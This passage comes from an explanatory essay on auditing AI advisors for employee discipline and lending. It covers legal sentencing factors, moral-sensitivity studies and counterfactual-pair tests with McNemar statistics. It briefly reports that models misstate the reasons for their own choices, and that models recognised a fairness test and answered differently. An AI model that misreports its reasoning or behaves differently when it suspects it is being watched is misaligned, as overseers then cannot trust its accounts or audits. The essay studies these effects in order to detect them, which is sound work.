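In November 2025 the U.S. Sentencing Commission deleted the departure rules from its guidelines, including the one on family ties. The guidelines had been advisory since the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Booker* (2005), and judges were increasingly ignoring departures and relying on the broad factors in the sentencing statute, which include the defendant's history and characteristics. Judges now calculate the recommended range and then weigh all the statutory factors, according to the National Law Review. The Commission meant the change to be "outcome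 neutral" and stated that judges may still consider the same facts. The amendment therefore doesn't necessarily make family ties count for more, but a judge who wants to give them weight no longer has to start from a statement that they ordinarily don't matter.

### Mere sympathy, and mercy

In *California v. Brown* (1987), the Supreme Court considered how far a decision-maker may respond to feeling. A jury had convicted Albert Brown of raping and murdering a 15-year-old girl. At the hearing on whether to execute him, relatives described his peaceful nature, a psychiatrist testified about his shame and fear, and Brown asked the jury for mercy. The judge told the jurors not to be swayed by "mere sentiment, conjecture, sympathy, passion, prejudice, public opinion or public feeling".

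The Court upheld this instruction by five votes to four. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that jurors would notice the word "mere" and disregard only sympathy that had no basis in the evidence. Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought that jurors could easily take the instruction as an order to ignore the mitigating evidence, and pointed out that prosecutors had encouraged them to do so.

Rehnquist's distinction is the right one for the employee's file, because it lets the father's illness count but not the letter's style. Brennan's worry is practical, since a manager who tells an AI advisor not to be swayed by sympathy may get a recommendation that ignores the illness too. It would be safer for the manager to name the facts that count.

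Brown asked for mercy, which means imposing a lighter penalty than someone deserves. Mitigation, by contrast, lowers the penalty she deserves. In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton, the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy argued that mercy is hard to justify in a judge. If special circumstances make a lighter sentence just, a judge who gives it is doing justice rather than showing mercy, and otherwise she is failing in her duty to do justice. A creditor, unlike a judge, may forgive a debt because it belongs to her. Justice Blackmun's dissent in *Brown*, however, called a jury's ability to respond with mercy a valuable part of capital sentencing.

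An employer is partly like Murphy's creditor, because the wages for the 31 hours are the company's money and its owner may let the employee keep them. But a manager who handles discipline for a whole department is more like the judge, since other employees can fairly expect the same treatment. An AI advisor has no claim of its own to waive, so it should recommend the penalty that the facts support and leave any mercy to a person with the authority to grant it, preferably one who will record the reason and treat the next employee the same way.

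### A list or open judgment

The Board considered keeping the twelve factors with a warning not to apply them mechanically. It decided against this because *Douglas* had contained that warning from the start, and the list had become a checklist anyway. It also rejected a shorter list, since people would argue that any omitted factor no longer counted.

These are fair objections to a list used by managers and lawyers, but they apply differently to an AI advisor. A manager may resent spending an afternoon on twelve paragraphs, while a language model can write them in seconds. Empty recitation is a bigger danger with a model, because it can write a thoughtful paragraph about each factor whether or not the factor affected its recommendation. A completed list is therefore evidence that the advisor mentioned each factor, but not that it weighed them.

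Under open judgment, the advisor must decide in each case which facts matter, and its choice may depend on which ones the file describes most vividly. If the advisor doesn't mention comparable cases, a reviewer can't tell whether it thought them unimportant or never considered them.

It is probably most sensible to use a list to gather facts and judgment to weigh them. The advisor would have to report an answer or "not known" for each item and could add anything the list omits. It would not have to give the items fixed weights or treat every item as relevant in every case. The Board's rule allows agencies to keep using internal aids of this kind.

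### Two ways through the timesheet file

The *Douglas* factors never applied to private companies, but the employee's company could borrow them. The table goes through her file using all twelve.

| Factor | What the file shows | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seriousness | She knowingly claimed 31 false hours | Heavier |
| 2. Job and responsibilities | Not known whether she approves other people's hours | Heavier if she does |
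| 3. Past discipline | None | Lighter |
| 4. Past work | Nine years' service | Lighter |
| 5. Manager's confidence in her | Damaged, though she was honest when asked | Somewhat heavier |
| 6. Consistency with similar cases | Not known | Could go either way |
| 7. The employer's penalty guidance | Anything from a written warning to dismissal | None, because the range is too wide |
| 8. Notoriety | No sign that anyone outside the company knows | None |
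| 9. Notice of the rule | She knew the claim was false, but may not have known about leave | Slightly lighter if nobody told her |
| 10. Potential for rehabilitation | She admitted it, and the situation is over | Lighter |
| 11. Mitigating circumstances | She was caring for her dying father | Lighter if the dates match |
| 12. Other penalties available | Repayment, suspension, checks on her timesheets | Counts against dismissal |

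On these facts, it would be reasonable for her to repay the wages, serve a two-week unpaid suspension and receive a written warning that another false claim will lead to dismissal. A warning alone would be too light for deliberate false claims, and dismissal would end her employment after nine good years over something that is unlikely to happen again. Her letter expressing shame adds almost nothing, because her admission already counts under factor 10 and she wrote the letter after her manager had found out.

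The recommendation is provisional until the company supplies the missing facts. If her manager refused her leave, the suspension should be shorter. If the company dismissed someone last year who made a similar claim while nursing a parent, it should explain why it is treating her differently or accept that the dismissal was too harsh.

An advisor using open judgment could reach the same recommendation. It might reason that she lied about her hours under severe strain that has now ended, and that the company can protect itself without losing her. It could also defend dismissal by arguing that the company can't check every timesheet and has to be able to trust the people who fill them in. If she were a federal employee, the Board might uphold a dismissal under its deferential review, and a two-week suspension would be too short for her to appeal to the Board. With that much discretion, the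 eloquence of a letter could determine whether she gets a warning or loses her job.

The list makes the most difference to the colleague who said only that he would pay the money back. For him, the answer to factor 11 would be "not known", so the advisor would have to ask the manager to find out before recommending anything. Under open judgment, nothing in his file would prompt the advisor to ask.

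## Whether models can sort relevant from irrelevant details

If a company gave the AI advisor the raw file and let it decide which facts matter, nobody would have to list considerations, trace how each one connects to the decision's purpose or fill in twelve factors. Whether this is wise depends on how well models pick out relevant facts unaided. Researchers have mostly tested that on everyday moral problems, so the results apply only indirectly to hiring, lending and discipline.

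### Scenarios that give the answer away

Many tests make it too easy for models to pick out the relevant details. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that test writers usually leave out irrelevant details, use verbs such as "steal" and "lie" that signal what is at stake, and end with a question that announces a dilemma. Readers also assume that anything mentioned in a short story must matter. A manager who types "she lied about her hours while her father was dying" has likewise selected the details for an AI advisor and signaled why they matter. The real file might contain nine months of timesheets, some emails about parking, and a request for leave that nobody answered.

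The researchers ran two experiments to measure how much this tidying helps. Respondents read a scenario, listed its morally relevant features, weighted each one, explained why it mattered, reached an overall judgment and named any further information they would want. The six models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. All date from 2024 or early 2025 and are now old.

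The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published collections and compared the models with lay people. The second used 12 scenarios based on an unpublished collection. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the loaded language and surround the relevant features with irrelevant details, and added answers from professional philosophers. In each experiment, nearly 600 people recruited online compared pairs of answers and chose the better one for each task.

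A statistical model then gave each source of answers a strength, β, such that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_i − β_j))

Lay people's answers have a strength of zero. The table converts the published strengths into the chance that assessors would prefer a model's list of relevant features to a lay person's.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
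| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |

On the published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than lay people at any of the five tasks. On the new scenarios, three models did worse at noticing what mattered, and two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, also did worse at weighting it. All six still explained their reasons and drew conclusions about as well as lay people did. A manager therefore can't tell from a well-argued recommendation whether the model overlooked something relevant, such as an unanswered leave request.

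The philosophers did no better than lay people at any task. Perhaps their training doesn't help with such scenarios, or perhaps lay assessors don't recognize the benefit.

The reversal is modest. Even at the largest gap, assessors would prefer the lay person's list 59 times in 100. The scores are also relative, so some of the models' apparent decline could come from better human answers. For the second experiment, the researchers recruited new lay respondents and used only the best human answer to each scenario. The assessors' location might also matter, since most lived in North America in the first experiment and in the UK in the second.

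### A thousand cases with added noise

Zhu and Lazar (2026) wrote in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that, by mid-2026, research on models' moral abilities had reached "broadly pessimistic conclusions". Some of the researchers who ran the 2025 experiments got more encouraging results from a larger test. For this test, reported in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) introduced MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short moral cases written by GPT-5.4. The cases cover concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty in settings from family life to public institutions.

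The researchers changed each case in ways that shouldn't matter morally. They put an unrelated happy, neutral or sad short story before it, added irrelevant details to the case itself (including some that would matter in other circumstances), or placed it after an unrelated chat between a user and a chatbot. They then asked eight models, all current in early 2026, to list the morally relevant features with and without the changes. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B.

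The number of features changed significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and change. To find out whether the content changed too, the researchers used software that turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. The cosine similarity of two such lists is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing. For each feature in one answer, A, they found the closest feature in the other, B, and averaged the results:

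S(A, B) = (1 / |A|) × Σ_a max_b cos(a, b)

They also ran the comparison in the other direction. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, while answers to unrelated cases scored 0.57 to 0.69. A much smaller and weaker model sometimes scored no better than the unrelated answers, so the measure can detect at least some failures.

However, a model can give stable answers that are wrong. If it listed the dispatcher's baby as a reason for doubt every time it saw her file, with or without a sad story, it would look stable. A model that answered every case with "honesty, fairness and respect" would also look stable. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge this and call stability necessary but not sufficient. They rely partly on earlier research showing that models do well on clean cases, but an error in the clean case would carry over to the noisy one.

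Averaging causes another problem that matters more for an AI advisor. Suppose a model lists nine proper considerations for a dispatcher, then adds "family commitments" as a tenth when her letter mentions the baby. If the nine match their counterparts at 0.86 and the tenth matches nothing better than 0.40, the average is still 0.81. That is within the range the eight models achieved, yet the tenth item could lose her the job. The researchers interpret the changing counts as differences in format, but they concede that their measure may be too coarse and miss some real moral changes.

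A stable list also doesn't guarantee a stable decision. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine models in charge of simulated tasks and reworded the instructions without changing any relevant fact. In one task, a support agent had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had already turned it down as too expensive. The researchers ran each of five wordings 100 times and recorded how often the model acted. With the stakes held constant, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate differed between wordings by up to 99 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate differed by up to 97 points, although its lists were stable in MORPH-1K.

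Those are the worst results from three tasks designed so that either option was defensible. Wording would presumably matter less in a file with an obvious answer, but people tend to ask for advice when they can't easily decide. In such cases, an advisor might list the same facts in two answers and make opposite recommendations.

### How to tell reasoning from imitation

A correct recommendation may not show that a model can sort relevant considerations from irrelevant ones. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguished moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them based on the relevant considerations. They called the difficulty of telling the two apart the facsimile problem. A model trained on thousands of discussions of lying, loyalty and theft can reproduce people's usual conclusions without following the reasoning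 behind them.

UAB Reporter (2026), published by the university where one of the paper's authors teaches, describes the evidence the authors want. The test questions have to be new to the model, and some should be designed to mislead a system that guesses the expected answer. Testers should ask the same question in different formats, because models have given opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they could reply freely or had to choose from a list. When asking whether a lie is wrong, for example, testers should also vary relevant facts, such as whether it conceals a surprise party, separately from irrelevant ones, such as whether someone told it on a Monday or a Tuesday.

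The employee's file could be used for this kind of test. Suppose an advisor recommends suspension instead of dismissal because she was caring for her dying father. A tester could change the dates so that her father died six months before the first false entry. The letter would be just as sad, but his illness would no longer explain her absences. If the advisor still cites her caregiving, it is probably repeating a familiar pattern. The tester could then restore the dates and change only the weekday on which she wrote the letter, which should not affect the recommendation. The advisor has to pass both tests, because one that ignored everything about her father would easily pass the second.

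*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes challenging individual steps of a model's argument, on the theory that an imitated argument should break down under questioning. I find this less convincing than changing the file, because a model that can imitate an argument can probably also imitate a defense of it.

The distinction matters even to a manager who only wants good recommendations, because nobody can check an advisor on every file it will ever see. If it got the test files right because they resembled well-known cases, its record is little evidence of how it will handle an unusual one, such as that of the colleague who offered to repay the money and didn't mention his father.

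### What models endorse and what moves them

One way to find out what a model counts as relevant is to ask it. Economists call the answer a stated preference, and they call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. In an early experiment with immigration files, the two differed.

In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as US immigration officers and choose between two applicants, 10,000 times each. The applicants differed at random in nine respects, including education, job plans and gender. In separate interviews, GPT-3.5 wrote that "gender should not influence immigration decisions", but its choices slightly favored women. According to a statistical model fitted to the choices, GPT-3.5 would choose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 58% of the time, and GPT-4 about 63%. The same calculation gives about 53% for participants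 in the original human experiment.

Gender was still among the least influential of the nine attributes, and both models are now obsolete. The experiment is mainly useful as a reminder that a model's general answers can favor excluding an attribute that still affects its decisions.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) looked for such gaps across 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness and other subjects. For example, they asked models whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then made them choose "he" or "she" for a nurse and an engineer. The probability of following a given principle differed between the general question and the concrete choices by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

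Some of those differences aren't inconsistencies. One general question was whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner, which is about human behavior, not the model's own principles. Another was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, while a later version required sacrificing two. Someone could consistently answer those two versions differently.

A cleaner test asks about the very choice the model has just made. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four small models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The models also named the attribute that had mattered most. From 400 pairs of options per subject, shown in several arrangements, the researchers estimated how strongly each attribute influenced a model's choices:

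ln(p / (1 − p)) = β_0 + Σ_f β_f d_f

Here *p* is the probability of choosing the first option, d_f is that option's advantage on attribute *f*, and β_f is the weight on *f* inferred from the choices. The attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice counted as the real driver.

The formula predicted 80% of the models' choices on new pairs, so the choices were far from random. But the attribute a model named matched the one inferred to have driven its choice only 61% of the time. Part of the mismatch may come from errors in the formula, which predicted a fifth of the choices wrongly.

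The researchers also replaced one of the drug attributes with a plainly irrelevant one, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. Models named these in at most 0.3% of cases, and according to the formula, they were the driver in less than 2%. Even small models can apparently disregard an irrelevant fact with no emotional pull, but an emotional detail, such as a baby or a dying father, is a harder test.

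In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) studied a related gap in lending, between the policy a lender gives a model and the weights implied by its decisions. Using an old set of German credit files, they compared a bank's past ratings with those of five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. On 600 files, half of which the bank had rated good, the models agreed with the bank between 44% and 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The share of applicants they rated good ranged from 5.5% to 68%.

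The researchers then described the bank's weights to the models, calling some facts strong indicators and others weak ones. Agreement between the bank's weights and the models', measured on a scale from −1 to 1, rose for every model but never exceeded 0.21. This was partly because the models did not give sex, marital status and foreign-worker status the weight the bank had given them. A US lender would welcome that for sex and marital status, but even a lender with a lawful policy could not assume that the model would follow it.

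Written guidance worked better in the same researchers' test on fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A description of the court's past weighting raised GPT-5.4-nano's agreement from −0.21 to about 0.70. A company therefore has to check whether guidance works for the particular model and decision. Reading the advisor's explanations isn't enough, because a model can leave out a factor that changed its decision.

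### Letting the model list but not rule

An AI advisor can reasonably list candidate considerations, and a person can quickly cross out any that don't belong. Omissions are more serious, and the 2025 experiments suggest that models may overlook facts buried in a messy file. The company can reduce this risk by running the file several times, combining the lists, and asking the manager to add anything missing. The advisor should put each fact on its own line, quote the sentence it came from, and mark items that seem irrelevant instead of deleting them. It should also list what further information would help. In the second experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than lay people at identifying such information, though worse at spotting relevant features.

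Ruling on each item in the list is different because the organization has to defend the ruling. None of these experiments shows that a model can make such rulings reliably in hiring, lending or discipline.

Someone at the freight company can decide once, for all files, that applicants' family circumstances don't count but their availability for shifts does. The advisor then has the narrower task of matching each item on its list to a written ruling, and the company can test how well it does this. If an applicant writes that she can work weekends only while her mother is well enough to babysit, the sentence falls partly under both rulings, so the advisor should send it to a person.

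## Testing whether a consideration changes the advice

After a company decides which considerations should count, it can test whether its AI advisor follows that decision by changing only one consideration in a person's file and checking whether the recommendation changes. Asking the advisor isn't enough, because models often misidentify the reasons for their own choices. The two versions of the file are called a counterfactual pair, and a change of recommendation between them is called a flip.

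If the credit union's advisor approves the borrower when his letter includes the plea and rejects him when it doesn't, the plea may have changed the advice. But one such change is weak evidence, because the advice might also differ between two runs of the same file or after a trivial change in wording. Most of the method consists of ruling out these other explanations.

### From résumés to prompts

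Researchers tested employers in this way long before they tested models. In some American studies, pairs of trained actors, one white and one Black or Hispanic, went to the same job interviews. But no two actors match exactly, and these actors knew the study's purpose. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) avoided both problems by using written applications instead of actors, as British researchers had done since at least 1970.

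In 2001 and 2002, researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Most employers received four, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé chosen at random got a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other got a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh. The researchers picked the names from birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each one. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people didn't recognize them as distinctively Black names, even though they were in the birth records.

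Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. An applicant with a Black name would have needed about eight more years of experience to make up the difference. For 8.39% of ads, the employer favored the applicants with white names, and for 3.48% the employer favored those with Black names. For 83% of ads, the employer called nobody, so those ads can't be used to tell whom the employer preferred.

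A name can suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this by looking up what share of mothers of babies with each name had finished high school. Within each race and sex, names given by better-educated mothers got no more callbacks than the others.

An employer would notice the same résumé arriving twice under different names, so the researchers could compare only groups of résumés. A language model normally starts each conversation afresh, so a tester can give it both versions of one file.

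Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They tested Claude 2.0, which is long obsolete, so their results are now historical. They had a language model write yes-or-no questions about decisions ranging from small business loans to parole, and kept 70 of the 96 it produced. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 prompts. In a second version, names implied the person's race and gender.

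The researchers recorded the model's probability of answering yes and converted it to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). An increase of 1 on this scale raises a probability of 50% to 73%. Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and people who weren't white over white men, and it was less favorable to people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when the model had to infer them from names. The pattern held across six rewritings of the questions, including one with typos and one in emotional language, and the emotional language made it stronger.

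This design did not measure how much the answers would change after an equally small edit that left the meaning the same. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) added that check and put the same 70 questions to two Llama models. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger model's log odds of answering yes by 1.00 on average. But none of the 14 changes of race, gender or age changed the answers significantly more than a paraphrase of the same size did.

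That doesn't rule out an effect in the Llama models, because the comparison measured how far answers moved but not in which direction. If paraphrases push some answers up and others down, a consistent shift in one direction could still be real.

### Building the test

The credit union could test whether pleas affect its advisor as follows.

1. Before running anything, write down the consideration, the ruling on it, and the result that would count as a failure.
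2. Choose several hundred files on which either recommendation is plausible. They can be real applications with the names removed.
3. Write two versions of each file. One contains the plea, and the other has a neutral passage of equal length in the same place.
4. Write a third version in which a legitimate fact changes enough to alter the right answer.
5. Run every version several times, each in a new conversation with the same settings.
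6. Count the flips in each direction separately.
7. Set a stricter threshold for statistical significance if the test covers more than one consideration.

The neutral passage might describe the weather on the day the borrower applied. It serves as a control, because almost any edit changes some answers. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1% of the time when they reworded a single sentence instead. A tester with only the first figure would probably have reported that the model was sensitive to gender.

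The passages need to be about the same length because bigger edits cause more flips. On one question about patient care, a small Llama model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of the text changed by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) kept the two passages within 10% of each other in length in an experiment with sympathetic stories. If the tester replaces words instead of adding them, as when changing a name, the right comparison is a paraphrase that changes the same number of words.

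Running the unchanged file many times is useful but can't replace the neutral passage. It reveals how much the advice varies by chance, but not how much it depends on wording. Yang and colleagues found 14 effects that exceeded chance variation between runs, and 12 of them disappeared when compared with paraphrases. (The two statistical tests also differed in other ways, which may explain part of the drop.)

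The third version of the file is a positive control, with a change that should affect the advice. The credit union could raise the borrower's credit score from 652 to 700. If the advisor still rejects him, it may be ignoring the whole file, so the test can't show that it disregards the plea in particular. Résumé quality served this purpose in the 2004 experiment. Better résumés raised the callback rate for white names from 8.5% to 10.8%, so employers were evidently reading them, although the gain for Black names was too small to be statistically significant.

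A positive control can also show how small an effect the test would miss. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, planted artificial disparities of known size in a set of rankings. When they planted a disparity of 0.50, they recovered 0.48. When they planted 0.10, they recovered 0.08, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance on each file, but even 400 runs of one application reveal very little about other applications. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, but built those requests from only 12 basic profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, which they list as a limitation.

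### Four hundred loan applications

Suppose the credit union has ruled that a hardship story doesn't count unless it explains something in the credit record. It takes 400 past applications with credit scores between 640 and 659 and makes two versions of each. One version includes a story about how hard the year has been and how much the loan would mean to the applicant's family, and the other includes a neutral passage of the same length. The credit union runs each version through the AI advisor five times and records the majority recommendation. As a positive control, it raises the scores to 700, and nearly all the rejections become approvals.

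| | Approved with neutral passage | Rejected with neutral passage |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved with hardship story** | 212 | 31 |
| **Rejected with hardship story** | 14 | 143 |

In 355 pairs the story made no difference to the recommendation. The other 45 are flips: 31 applicants got the loan only with the story, and 14 only without it. If the story had no effect in either direction, the flips should divide roughly evenly, like 45 tosses of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

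(31 − 14)² / (31 + 14) = 17² / 45 = 6.42

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 1.1% of the time. The formula is an approximation, and the exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.016. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of the test and preferred the approximation because the exact version is too cautious. They also recommended a compromise called the mid-p test, which gives 0.011 here.

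The story raised the approval rate by 17 / 400, or 4.25 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

√(45 − 17² / 400) / 400 = 0.0166, or 1.66 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about 1.0 to 7.5 points.

If this were the only consideration tested, the credit union could conclude that hardship stories affect its advisor. But suppose it tested 20, including spelling mistakes, religious phrases and mentions of children. Even if none had any effect, the chance that at least one would produce a p-value below 0.05 is about 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The hardship story's p-value of 0.011 is well above that, so the credit union hasn't established an effect.

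It hasn't shown that the effect is negligible either. To do that, it has to decide in advance how large a difference it could ignore. Suppose it handles 2,000 borderline applications a year and would tolerate at most 60 extra approvals or rejections, so it chooses 3 points in either direction. The whole interval would have to lie between −3 and +3, but this one extends to 7.5, so an auditor who wrote "no significant effect" and passed the advisor would be making a serious mistake.

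Vohra and Ravikiran decided beforehand that a racial penalty of less than 0.067 places in a ranking of four applicants would be too small to matter. After collecting extra data on hiring, they could rule out any hiring penalty above 0.052 places, which is below that threshold. In lending and triage, they could rule out only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232 places, so those results remained undecided.

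The credit union's best next step is to test the hardship story alone on new files, with the ordinary significance threshold of 0.05. If the true effect is 4.25 points and flips are as common as before, about 490 new pairs would give the credit union an 80% chance of detecting that effect. It should probably use more, because the story stood out among 20 considerations, and effects chosen that way tend to shrink when retested.

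### Files on which nothing could flip

Clear-cut files can hide a consideration's influence, as the dispatcher's scores illustrated. Employers who called nobody back had the same effect in the résumé experiment. Tamkin and colleagues used log odds partly because a model that already answers yes 95% of the time can't become much more favorable.

Comparing probabilities also helps testers find changes too small to reverse the recommendation. If an applicant's chance of approval falls from 95% to 85%, the model still recommends approval in most runs. Some companies don't let users see their models' probabilities, so an outside tester may have to estimate them from repeated runs.

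The remedy is to test close calls, meaning files on which the recommendation varies from run to run. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, did this for systems that show a model similar past decisions alongside a written policy. They wrote 310 requests for refunds, repairs and other claims under paraphrased versions of nine public policies, such as Airbnb's refund rules. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times, and they kept the 65 it approved one, two or three times.

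Four runs turned out to be too few. In 34 more runs of each, only 24 of the 65 requests stayed between 25% and 75% approval. Even a request that a model approves 95% of the time has almost a one in five chance of at least one rejection in four runs. Ten or twenty runs would be a better filter. The tester should then run both versions again instead of reusing the runs that selected the file, since some of those results were flukes.

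Yao and colleagues showed the model each request with three nearly identical past cases, and changed either the recorded decisions or the facts of those cases. In one example, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in an Airbnb runs out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved this request in three of six runs when it saw no past cases. It never approved the request when the three similar cases were marked as denied, and approved it every time when the same cases were marked as approved.

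Across all 65 requests, changing the recorded decisions from denied to approved raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 points. In a separate run, telling the model not to rely on recorded decisions reduced the effect from 39.0 points to 29.1. Telling it that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria determine the outcome reduced the effect to 21.8 points.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the cases were shown without their decisions, strong ones made approval less likely than weak ones did. Having only ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience compared with having no running water. The table gives both effects in percentage points.

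| Model | Past decisions marked approved instead of denied | Strong past cases instead of weak ones, no decisions shown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Not detected | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Not detected | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not detected | −19.0 |

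A credit union that shows its advisor past loan files for consistency should check the decisions in them. If a soft-hearted loan officer approved several borrowers who pleaded last year, the advisor may copy those approvals even though it has been told to ignore pleas.

The researchers picked requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, which may not have been close for the other models. Anyone auditing a different advisor has to use that advisor to find the close calls. An effect measured on close calls also overstates the effect on all applications. If close calls make up a tenth of a lender's files and the advice never changes on the rest, a 39-point effect on close calls is about 4 points overall. The 39-point figure matters to a borderline applicant, but the 4-point figure is more useful for estimating how many people the influence affects.

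### Smuggled evidence and other faults

An emotional story may also contain information. If the tester adds both the daughter's surgery and the plea, the advice could change as a sensible response to the surgery, so the credit union should test the two separately. Even a plea alone carries some information, since borrowers on Prosper who pleaded defaulted more often. Bertrand and Mullainathan faced a similar problem and signaled race with names rather than membership in a minority organization, because they thought membership would convey more than race.

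*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) edited facts in Chinese court documents to see whether models would give a different sentence. When it varied the defendant's occupation, it excluded bribery cases, because a defendant's job can be legally relevant in them.

Edits can also produce files that no real applicant would send. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) point out that one automated test created an unlikely combination by giving a man called Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation. A person should read a sample of the pairs and discard any that look odd.

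An odd file may also alert the model that someone is testing it. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to testing and gender. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under names suggesting different races. The models ranked the applications equal every time. When asked to describe the purpose of the request in their own words, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. That figure fell to 2% when the researchers spread the names over applications of varying quality.

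The ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, because the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby. But a test in which applicants differ only in race can't reveal much. Testing one ordinary-looking file at a time avoids this problem, and it also avoids the effect of list order. The models gave the first applicant on the list a slight advantage, about as large as any demographic effect in the study. If the advisor will rank applicants in practice, the tester should shuffle their order.

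Averages can hide flips that go in opposite directions. In a second version of the past-cases experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 showed no detectable overall response to the recorded decisions, but marking past cases as approved made it more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20. If the credit union's 45 flips had split 23 to 22, the average effect would have been almost zero, even though about one applicant in nine got a different answer. Some of those flips would be due to chance, so it helps to know how often two neutral passages produce them. Hu and colleagues report inconsistency (any change in the sentence) separately from bias (a systematic change in one direction).

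A test also needs more than one wording of the question. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) put 200 stereotype statements to eight models and found that 17.1% of the answers changed across five equivalent questions. With three attempts each, rewording the question changed 10.5% of answers, while repeating it changed 6.3%. For a fixed number of requests, scores were off by an average of 10.63 points when every request used the same prompt template, and by 1.86 when the requests were spread at random over many conditions.

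The same applies to how the file presents the consideration. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares several ways of indicating that a user is Black or white, including dialect. Testing a single cue gave a different direction of bias from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The credit union should therefore write several different pleas and several versions of the instructions, and divide its runs among them.

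Every variation has to use the same files on both sides of the comparison, though. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions and compared names on the same applications, the models' scores differed by 0.01 points on a five-point scale. An earlier comparison had seemed to show that the rewording lowered scores for applicants with Black names by 0.32 points, but in that part of the study, the Black names were on weaker applications.

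### Whether the influence is wrong

Even a perfect test would show only how much a consideration changes the advice, not whether it should. Yang and colleagues say that their method measures "sensitivity, not appropriateness", and Arcuschin and colleagues call a factor they detect a candidate for further audit, not a finding of discrimination. Tamkin and colleagues left open whether anyone should correct Claude 2.0's preference for women and non-white people, because people disagree about affirmative action.

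The credit union has to interpret its flips according to its own ruling and the law. If it has excluded pleas, an advisor that approves loans because of them is faulty. A lender whose board has decided to take some extra risk for members in trouble might be satisfied with the same 31 approvals.

The tester should also include considerations that ought to count, such as the borrower's explanation of his missed payments, because an advisor whose advice never changes may be ignoring those too. The tester should record beforehand which way each consideration should move the advice.

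## What tests with sympathetic stories have found

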